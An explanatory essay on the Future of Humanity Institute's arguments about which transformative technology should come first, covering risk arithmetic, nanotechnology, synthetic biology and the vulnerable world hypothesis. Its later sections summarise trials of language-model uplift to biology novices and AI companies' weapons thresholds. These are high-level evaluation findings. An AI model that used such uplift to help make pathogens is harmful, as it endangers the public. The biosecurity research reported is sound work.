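# Which Transformative Technology Should Come First, and When: The Future of Humanity Institute's Arguments

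## The Future of Humanity Institute and the idea of steering the order of technologies

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-run prospects and the technologies that might improve or end them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years. Six of its researchers matter most for the question of which technologies should come first: Bostrom; Anders Sandberg, who wrote a roadmap for brain emulation with him; Carl Shulman, who wrote about embryo selection with Bostrom; the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a 2020 book on existential risk; Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI hired in 2011 to work on AI safety; and Eric Drexler, an early theorist of molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build objects by placing molecules precisely. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze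 the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

The institute came to the question of ordering through its work on other subjects. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that it spent its early years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, and that in 2007 it held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In Chapter 14, he asks in what order enhancement, emulation, nanotechnology and AI should arrive.

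The idea is older than FHI. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Its policy proposals included deliberately steering the order in which technologies appear. Bostrom was at Yale when the paper came out, and FHI's list of key papers labels it "pre-FHI".

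### If somebody will build it anyway

A common objection to slowing down a technology is that the attempt is futile. If the technology is feasible, someone will build it, and the more powerful it is, the more certain this becomes. Bostrom notes that scientists almost never make this argument against increasing their own funding, though it would apply there just as well. Self-interest is one explanation, but he also offers a more respectable one. If a technology gives its inventors a small benefit but does everyone a larger harm, a country that expects the harm to come regardless may as well develop the technology and take the benefit, and other countries can reason the same way.

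In his reply to the futility argument, he accepts nearly all of its premise. His technological completion conjecture holds that if research and development do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns whether an advanced civilization, or some small group inside it, could get a significant capability if it wanted to, and does not require every possible machine to be built. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever make.

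Sandberg supports the conjecture with old ideas that were later realized. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters followed some centuries later. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. This is thin evidence for completion because it starts from the successes, and it is hard to identify a feasible idea that humanity will never pursue. The Babbage case is better evidence that the timing of a technology could vary widely even if completion is true. Sandberg adds that workshops in Babbage's day could probably have met the tolerances his machine needed. If so, the machine was feasible for well over a century before anyone finished it.

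That looseness is enough for Bostrom's argument. Even if every important capability is eventually developed, it matters when it is developed, who develops it and what else exists by then, and funding decisions can affect all of these. He also points out that the conjecture applies only if research continues. Research might stop, for example because of an existential catastrophe.

The order in which two technologies arrive can by itself make a large difference to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a weapon appears in 2040 and the defence against it in 2050, and that in each year without the defence there is a 2% chance that somebody uses the weapon to catastrophic effect. The chance of catastrophe over the decade is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the dates are swapped and the defence works perfectly, the chance is zero, although the world has the same two inventions by 2050 in either case.

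### Differential technological development

In 2002 Bostrom based his case for this idea on the weakness of bans. In a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, he thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can tolerate a few violations because they do limited damage, but a single violation of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could wipe out humanity. He argued that people can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this policy differential technological development.

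In biology, for example, he argued for speeding up vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and for delaying biological warfare agents and the means of spreading them for as long as possible. He counted work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral, except for work by countries "we identify as responsible", where it would add to their lead. That exception is highly political, since the countries left out would presumably consider different countries responsible.

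In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom keeps the policy and ties it more closely to existential risk. He proposes judging a policy by how much of an advantage it gives desirable kinds of development over undesirable ones. By that test, a general boost to science that brings a weapon and the defence against it forward by the same five years achieves nothing.

His view of AI also became more complicated between the two works. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it would help with many other dangers, and he said it was desirable to get it early. In 2014 he treated order and date separately. It might be better for superintelligence to come before certain other dangerous technologies, even if the year it arrives hardly matters. Building it may also become less dangerous over time, as researchers make progress on the control problem,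 which is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend, or at least not do catastrophic harm. Someone could therefore want AI to come before a rival technology and also want both to come later.

There is no controlled historical test of these ideas, so Sandberg imagines two alternative histories. Nothing obvious required long sea voyages to come before vaccines, and he says the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics if the order had been reversed. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, there is at least some chance that people would have been living off the planet by the time a nuclear war could threaten everyone on it. Both scenarios require more than a change in order. Vaccines would have helped only if the ships carried them and somebody on board cared to use them, and a rocket is a long way from a self-sufficient colony. Still, the examples make it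 plausible that the actual order was partly accidental. Sandberg also gives cases where it was not, since telescopes required clear glass and the telegraph required electricity. Whether anyone can deliberately change the order where it is flexible remains contested, even after Sandbrink and colleagues restated the idea in 2022 to focus on how technologies reduce one another's risks.

### State risk and step risk

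Bostrom imagines a lever that speeds up or slows down large-scale changes in technology, political structure and culture, while births, deaths and daily life continue at their usual pace. If the lever sped up everything equally, it would make no difference. His answer to which way we should pull it depends on a distinction between two kinds of risk.

A state risk grows with the time spent in a given condition. For example, each year that rival countries have nuclear arsenals and no authority above them adds to the chance of a war that ends civilization. A step risk comes from making a transition and ends when the transition is over. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the risk.

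As an invented example, suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year and there is one dangerous transition ahead, with a step risk of 10%. Making the transition safely ends the state risk. If *p* is the yearly state risk, *n* the number of years before the transition and *s* the step risk, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ(1 − *s*).

| Path | Years before the transition | Accumulated state risk | Step risk | Total risk |
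|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | 4.9% | 10% | 14.4% |
| Slow, preparation no better | 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 18.6% |
| Slow, preparation much better | 100 | 9.5% | 4% | 13.1% |

Halving the wait roughly halves the state risk but doesn't change the step risk. With these figures, the fast path is safer unless people use the slow path's extra fifty years to prepare and bring the step risk below about 5.4%.

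Bostrom judges the present level of existential state risk to be low. If technology were frozen where it is, he thinks a catastrophe within a decade or so would be very unlikely. He concludes that a decade's delay would add little risk and might allow valuable preparation, so the pace of development matters mainly because it affects how well prepared humanity is for the important steps. However, he gives no yearly figure for state risk, and his conclusion is sensitive to it. At 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay offsets its added risk if it cuts a 10% step risk to about 9%. At 1% a year, it would have to cut the step risk to about 0.5%, which would be hard to achieve in a decade.

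Hurrying reduces state risk only if the world is safer after the transition, as Bostrom says. If the arsenals and rivalries survive intact, the exposure continues however early the transition comes.

Bostrom classes the creation of superintelligence as a step risk only if takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, is fast. The danger would then depend on the preparations people had made, and it might matter little whether the passage took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. A takeoff lasting decades would presumably be more like a state risk, with the world exposed throughout. Takeoff could be fast if there were a hardware overhang, meaning that when the software for advanced AI arrived, there was already far more computing power than one such system needs. A fast takeoff would make a singleton more likely. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom describes a singleton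 as a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level, such as a world government.

### Technology coupling

The timing of one technology often cannot be changed independently of others. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for two technologies whose timing is predictably related, because developing one strongly tends to lead to the other. The other may be a necessary precursor, or an application so obvious that nobody will resist it.

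Coupling can make it a mistake to pursue the technology we most want. Suppose *Y* is the best technology to get first, *Z* is acceptable and *X* is the worst. If work on *Y* produces *X* first, it would be better to aim for *Z* from the start. Bostrom's main example is brain emulation. The research might produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain, before it produces an emulation. He also mentions looser links. Emulation research would advance neuroscience in general, and with it lie detection and techniques for manipulating minds, while some ways of enhancing human intelligence would lead to genetic engineering for other traits.

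Ranking technologies by desirability is therefore not enough to decide which to fund. Funders also need to know which other technologies each one would lead to, and Bostrom regards the strength of this coupling as debatable even in his own main example.

### Whose good counts

All the calculations above treat a catastrophe as equally bad whenever it happens and whoever is alive at the time. Bostrom distinguishes two perspectives on this. From the impersonal perspective, everyone counts equally whenever they live, and creating new people is good if their lives are worth living. From the person-affecting perspective, what matters is whether a policy serves people who already exist or who will exist whether or not it goes ahead.

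That last group is smaller than it sounds. Changing the arrival of a world-changing technology by twenty years would alter who meets whom and when, and therefore which children are born. Before long, almost everyone alive would owe their existence to the choice. For decisions this large, taking the person-affecting perspective comes close to considering only what is good for people alive today.

Because those people are mortal, the two standpoints can lead to different conclusions about timing. Bostrom had already seen in 2002 that if a highly advanced future is desirable partly because people now living get to enjoy it, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, unless there were a breakthrough in life extension or the dead were widely frozen for later revival. He said that the "if" concealed a deep problem about value, which he left unresolved.

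If ten years of delay would cut a step risk from 10% to 5%, and state risk is ignored, the delay looks good from an impersonal perspective because it raises the chance of a good long future from 90% to 95%. But for someone with a 1% chance of dying in any given year, the delay lowers the chance of living to see the good outcome from 90% to 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95, or about 86% (counting from the moment when the transition could have happened). For a younger person with a 0.1% yearly chance of dying, the delay raises that chance to about 94%, so it is worthwhile. The person-affecting perspective therefore does not necessarily favour haste. It takes into account that people may die while waiting, which the impersonal perspective leaves out, and how much this weighs against delay depends on how fast people are dying and how much safer the delay makes the transition.

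## Superintelligence before molecular nanotechnology

Bostrom's simplest argument about order is that superintelligence should come before molecular nanotechnology. Bostrom (2003) made it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, two years before he founded FHI. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that gamble whatever else it does. A superintelligence that turned out well could then help remove other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces its risks and then, if it survives them, those of superintelligence as well. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

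Nanotechnology would still arrive under this plan, perhaps very soon after superintelligence. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing and use it to make weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. The hope was that an agent with good aims, less prone to mistakes than people, would control the technology from the start.

When Bostrom restated the argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014, he dropped "as soon as possible" and argued that the order in which the technologies arrive matters more than the date, provided that the risks unrelated to future technology are small. He still thought there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it is the riskiest technology, because on his assumptions humanity faces the AI risk in either order but might avoid the nanotechnology risk by developing superintelligence first.

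### Which dangers he meant

In 2002 Bostrom described bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on dirt or other organic matter. This kind of nanotechnology has little to do with the coatings and fine powders now sold under that name. Someone who released the robots on purpose could destroy the biosphere by having them eat it, poison it or block out the sunlight. Bostrom thought such a robot would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, so safety would probably depend for a time on keeping the technology from people who would misuse it. That could be difficult, because developing the robots requires no rare isotopes and no large, recognizable factory.

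A defence against terrorists would still leave the danger of war between states. Bostrom cited an argument that molecular manufacturing would be more destabilizing than nuclear weapons because each rival would have a dominant incentive to keep adding weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first.

He worried less about an accidental "gray goo" scenario, in which self-copying machines escape and consume everything. Engineers could avoid self-copying, or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild. But he doubted that armed forces would always take such precautions. Nuclear engineering can also, in principle, be done with no chance of destroying the planet, yet large arsenals on alert carry a real risk of accidental war.

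Bostrom roughly ranked the ways that intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and gray goo sixth. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion. It understates his concern about AI, because he also listed flawed superintelligence among the disasters in which some advanced civilization survives but realizes very little of its potential.

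Other people who studied these risks gave similar weight to the two technologies a few years later. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008 for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. These were the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
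| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

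The respondents evidently shared Bostrom's view that weapons were the main danger from nanotechnology, since they rated weapons ten times as likely as an accident to cause extinction. For AI, their median estimates of the risk of a billion deaths and of extinction were the same, which suggests that many of them expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone.

This is a rough record of what respondents at one conference thought in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though some may have meant zero, and they warned that several biases probably affected the results. On policy, some respondents wanted no funding for technologies such as nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to ensure that the right people got them first.

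### The sum, and what can reverse it

Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and nanotechnology 5%. If AI comes first, and would remove the nanotechnology risk if it went well, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first and has no effect on the AI risk, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%.

Nanotechnology first can still win if it somehow makes the later arrival of AI safer. With an AI risk of *a* and a nanotechnology risk of *n*, it wins only if the AI risk falls below (*a* − *n*)/(1 − *n*). In the example that is about 5.3%, so the experience of living with nanotechnology would have to cut the AI risk nearly in half. Other invented figures give different thresholds:

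| AI risk | Nanotechnology risk | Total, AI first | Total, nanotechnology first | Nanotechnology first wins if it cuts the AI risk below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 19% | Cannot win |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 52.5% | 47.4% |

The last row shows why someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous should care least about getting it before nanotechnology. Choosing the right order reduces risk by only 2.5 percentage points, and a modest improvement in AI safety would reduce it by more.

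The calculation needs the chance of catastrophe once each technology exists, but the 2008 survey asked for the chance of extinction before 2100. A respondent who thought nanotechnology lethal but unlikely to arrive this century would therefore have given a low number. If the survey's medians were used anyway, 5% for AI and 5% for nanotechnology weapons, the total risk would be 5% with AI first and 9.75% with nanotechnology first. Developing nanotechnology first could then at best match the risk of developing AI first, and only by eliminating the AI risk completely.

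In a note to the 2014 chapter, Bostrom gave a reason why developing nanotechnology first might make AI safer. Facing an easier challenge first might force humanity to build better institutions and coordinate internationally before it faced the harder one, and nanotechnology is a less philosophically confusing threat than superintelligence. The argument is fair, but nuclear weapons, the obvious precedent, give it only mixed support. They led to arms control treaties, but the arsenals still exist. Bostrom had also observed in 2002 that the nuclear arms race happened even though people had predicted it.

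Bostrom allowed in 2014 that the AI risk could also fall because AI arrived later, after more work on the control problem. This is also a reason not to rush to build AI before nanotechnology. In the example, if rushing raised the AI risk above 14.5%, letting nanotechnology come first would have been better.

### What a successful AI would have to do

The 10% in the example already includes the chance that nobody manages to control the AI. But the argument also assumes that an AI that causes no catastrophe will then deal with nanotechnology, and this separate claim could easily be false.

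A capable AI might detect and stop a small group planning nanotechnology terrorism, but a nanotechnology arms race comes from rivalry between states, which AI doesn't automatically end. In his 2014 version, Bostrom said that superintelligence would eliminate many risks of war and technology races, at least if it forms a singleton. If two hostile governments each had an obedient superintelligence, each could order it to build nanotechnology weapons, and both would get them sooner. If half of the nanotechnology risk remained after a successful transition to AI, the total risk with AI first would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.975, or about 12.3%. If all of it remained, the two sequences would be equally dangerous.

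The AI would also have to stay well behaved for as long as the danger lasted. Bostrom thought in 2003 that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would keep it, because changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. He was reasoning about a machine with an explicitly stated top goal, and he recommended building one that way. Developers now train the leading AI systems on large amounts of data and cannot inspect them to find a single goal, so his argument doesn't directly apply to these systems.

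### Drexler's change of emphasis

Drexler did more than anyone to draw attention to the dangers of molecular nanotechnology, with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, but he still favoured starting the research early. As Bostrom reconstructs his reasoning, society would prepare seriously only once it took nanotechnology seriously, which would happen only once a large research effort was under way. An effort that began early would start from more primitive tools and take longer to succeed, leaving more time to prepare. Bostrom presents this as an example of an argument that relies on other people being irrational, and does not endorse it.

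Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that manufacturing systems don't need to move about, use natural resources, mutate or copy themselves (abstract reproduced in Boing Boing, 2004).

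Drexler's milder view applied only to accidents. In a press release about the paper, carried by SpaceDaily, he and Phoenix named deliberate abuse of the technology as a serious concern, and Drexler conceded that runaway replicators were theoretically possible. His revision therefore does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, which had rested mainly on deliberate misuse and arms races. If the survey medians roughly reflect the relative size of the risks, eliminating accidents would cut the nanotechnology risk by only about a tenth.

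A more serious challenge to the 5% figure is that people might build defences without a superintelligence. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann point out that researchers can simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they can build it. They propose using that interval to design a defence in the open, with many systems watching one another, and to deploy it in all countries at once. If this worked, it would shorten or remove the period of vulnerability that Bostrom feared. But it would require molecular-level monitoring and much better computer security than the world has. They note that governments and companies have responded weakly to large cyberattacks, which makes it hard to be confident that such a defence would be ready in time.

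### If nanotechnology brings AI with it

The two technologies are probably linked, although the calculation treats them as separate steps. Bostrom's 2003 list of applications for molecular manufacturing begins with very powerful computers. In 2014 he added that nanotechnology would make brain emulation and neuromorphic AI more feasible. If nanotechnology came first, AI might therefore follow soon afterwards, with less time to prepare and a large hardware overhang. If that raised the AI risk from 10% to 15%, the total risk of developing nanotechnology first would be about 19%.

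The coupling also lowers the nanotechnology risk. Much of that risk is a state risk, since each year without an adequate defence gives somebody another chance to attack. If the 5% builds up evenly over fifty years and superintelligence arrives after five, the risk falls to about 0.5%. Developing nanotechnology first would then carry a total risk of about 10.5% if the AI risk is unchanged, and about 15.4% if the AI risk is 15%. Nearly all of the difference between the two orders would come from the effect of faster computers on AI safety. That supports Bostrom's preferred order, though for a different reason from the one he gave in 2003.

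### Where the two technologies stand

Peterson and colleagues divide nanotechnology into four levels. The first includes chemical synthesis, nanolithography and biotechnology. At the second, molecules assemble themselves into precise structures or instruments move them mechanically. At the third, small machines produce other small things, as the machinery in living cells does. The fourth is high-throughput manufacturing with atomic precision, the only level at which they expect catastrophic risks. In the late 2010s, they wrote that this level was decades away and that every other risk they discussed was more urgent.

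As of October 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated anything at the fourth level. Researchers can move single atoms with microscope tips and fold DNA into chosen shapes, but these techniques are far from a working factory. AI systems that do many kinds of intellectual work are already sold to the public, and several companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler said that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that the situation had since reversed.

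Bostrom's preferred order looks like the default, which weakens the case for hurrying superintelligence. He acknowledged in 2014 that bringing superintelligence forward helps with other dangerous technologies only if it changes the order in which they arrive. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2035 and molecular manufacturing in 2070. Moving superintelligence to 2032 would not change the order, and would leave three fewer years to work on the control problem. Superintelligence could even be delayed by thirty years, to 2065, and still come first.

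That margin may be smaller than the dates suggest, because AI can speed up nanotechnology long before it becomes superintelligent. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for predicting protein structures with AI and designing new proteins by computer, and proteins are natural molecular machines. An AI good enough to help people design nanotechnology weapons, but not good enough to defend against them, would recreate the situation Bostrom wanted to avoid. How likely this is depends partly on how much of the remaining difficulty lies in design, where AI can help most directly, rather than in slow laboratory work. If design speeds up while construction remains slow, defenders will have more warning, though attackers can study the same designs.

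## Superintelligence before advanced synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new or altered organisms and genetic material. Unlike molecular nanotechnology, it is already dangerous. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk about how the risks had changed since his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord (2024) points to research that makes existing pathogens deadlier or more transmissible, and to laboratories' poor record of containing them. In his account, credible investigations split about evenly on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory. Superintelligence can no longer come before all of these dangers, but it could still come before advanced synthetic biology, which would let a small group design and release a pathogen much worse than nature produces.

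The yearly rate of this state risk also rises as the technology spreads. Ord notes that people with less skill and simpler laboratories can soon repeat the latest breakthroughs. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people who could, the more likely it is that one of them will. Suppose, hypothetically, that each year one capable person in ten million would try and succeed. The yearly chance of an attack would then be 0.01% with a thousand capable people, 1% with a hundred thousand, and 63% with ten million.

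Bostrom's 2014 argument for getting superintelligence before other dangerous technologies also applies to advanced synthetic biology. A superintelligence that turned out well could presumably detect a new pathogen early, design a vaccine quickly and notice people gathering what they need for an attack. If it came sooner, the world would spend fewer years exposed to these threats.

The argument is stronger here than for nanotechnology in one respect. Rival governments that each controlled an obedient superintelligence might use it to build nanotechnology weapons, but hardly any government wants terrorists to start a pandemic, so the rivals could work to prevent that without a singleton. Secret state weapons programmes are a harder case, especially if a government believed it could vaccinate its own population first.

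### The urn of inventions

Bostrom generalized the worry about small groups in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back after drawing it, and Bostrom thinks it has avoided a black ball so far more through luck than careful policy.

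Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which glass, metal and a battery are enough to make a nuclear weapon. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the alternative history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have faced a dilemma, because he could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, students shut out of the field would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity under strict surveillance.

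Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much less severe than existential catastrophe. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

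A period of vulnerability begins when someone discovers an easy method of destruction, and it ends when protection becomes affordable. If protection comes first, the period never begins. But nobody knows in advance which discovery will make destruction easy, so Bostrom says a general defence would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention. For biology he also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateurs, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't own the machines that make it.

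These narrower measures don't need a superintelligence. Worldwide surveillance would presumably need a lot of AI, but perhaps nothing smarter than a person. The paper therefore supports getting protection before the dangerous discovery, and superintelligence is only one possible source of protection.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog, that he had not seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. It is reasonable to ask for one, but the attacks that matter most would be too rare to form a useful series in time. In a forum discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis Nick Bostrom's new paper*, a commenter complained that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes disaster look inevitable, while granting that Bostrom doesn't claim this. The metaphor is also a poor guide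 to ordering, because a research funder usually has some idea of what a project is likely to produce, while someone drawing blindly from an urn can't choose the next ball.

### Ord's estimates, and what haste is worth

In 2020 Ord estimated a chance of about 1 in 10 that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He put the chance at about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* records his warning not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective. He said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude.

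In February 2024 Ord said that none of these estimates had changed much. He thought nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen, but it was unclear whether the risks from pandemics and AI had gone up or down. Covid had exposed weak institutions, but it had also shown that several vaccines could be ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years.

The pandemic figure is the more contested of the two. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, a critical blog post, argues that Ord doesn't give enough support for his estimate of 1 in 30. It adds that many of the estimates by the researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, and it finds little credible support even for these lower estimates. Ord's figure is close to the 2% median for extinction from an engineered pandemic in FHI's 2008 conference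 survey, but this agreement is weak evidence because the respondents belonged to much the same intellectual circle as Ord.

Suppose that Ord's figures are right, that AI carries a step risk of 10%, and that a successful superintelligence ends the biological risk completely. The benefit of getting superintelligence now instead of in ten years then depends on when the biological risk falls:

| How the 1 in 30 is spread over the century | Biological risk in the first ten years | Ten years sooner is better only if the AI risk stays below |
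|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.34% | 10.3% |
| Doubling every twenty years | 0.05% | 10.04% |
| All in the first ten years | 3.3% | 13% |

If the biological risk is spread evenly over time, hurrying would be a mistake even if it raised the AI risk only from 10% to 10.5%. If the biological risk doubles every twenty years, there is even less reason to hurry, because most of the danger comes late in the century and superintelligence only has to arrive before then. The reason to hurry is much stronger if the danger is concentrated in the next few years.

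The risk of the transition itself should be higher than Ord's 1 in 10, because his estimate covers a century in which people might never build such an AI. The table also leaves out pandemics that would kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity's prospects. Those are a strong reason to reduce biological risk, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

### The AI that comes before superintelligence

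The main objection to this ordering is that people will build many weaker AI systems on the way to superintelligence. Those systems may raise the biological risk years before a superintelligence can lower it. If the 1 in 30 risk were spread evenly over a century, and these systems multiplied it by ten for ten years, the risk in that decade alone would be 1 in 30.

AI can have this effect by spreading skills to more people and by speeding up biology itself. Ord expected language models to make it easier for bad actors to learn how to produce pathogens, unless developers removed that ability. As an example of faster research, he mentions that biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote his book, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold then predicted 200 million. He doesn't think this advance affects existential risk directly, but faster progress in biology leaves less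 time to anticipate new dangers.

According to the Hindustan Times article *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked. The article points out that a fairly small model can do such work if it has good biological data. Limits on the largest AI systems might therefore slow progress towards superintelligence without restricting some of the tools that matter most for biology.

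### What a laboratory trial found

The best direct evidence on whether chatbots give novices laboratory skills is a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with minimal laboratory experience on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading language models with the companies' safety filters off. Participants worked alone, without instructions, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

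Four people (5.2%) in the language model group completed the core sequence of tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could not detect a moderate effect, and the confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The language model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

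Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it made no clear difference on one long-form virology test. An obvious explanation for why novices gained less in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working there and cannot easily get from text.

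That explanation looks incomplete. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later read the trial participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with language models as having requested the right materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage might have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

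Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more generally that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works to prevent biological catastrophes. They make it plausible that a new trial would find a larger effect, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the size of the current effect is unknown.

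### Known weapons and new ones

The AI company Anthropic separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones. Its lower threshold, CB-1, covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers a model that could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats that model as past CB-1 but not CB-2, and says it still has several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

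The CB-1 judgment doesn't contradict the trial, which used models more than a year older. The judgment also doesn't show that a novice with Opus 5.5 would succeed in a laboratory.

The CB-2 judgment is less reassuring than it looks. In June, Anthropic wrote in its card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5 that its finding on novel weapons was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the novel-weapons threshold among its policy changes. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the threshold used to cover significant help to attackers in general and now covers only substitution for scarce experts, which he considers a weakening of the policy. A model could fall below the current CB-2 threshold and still make an expert team considerably faster.

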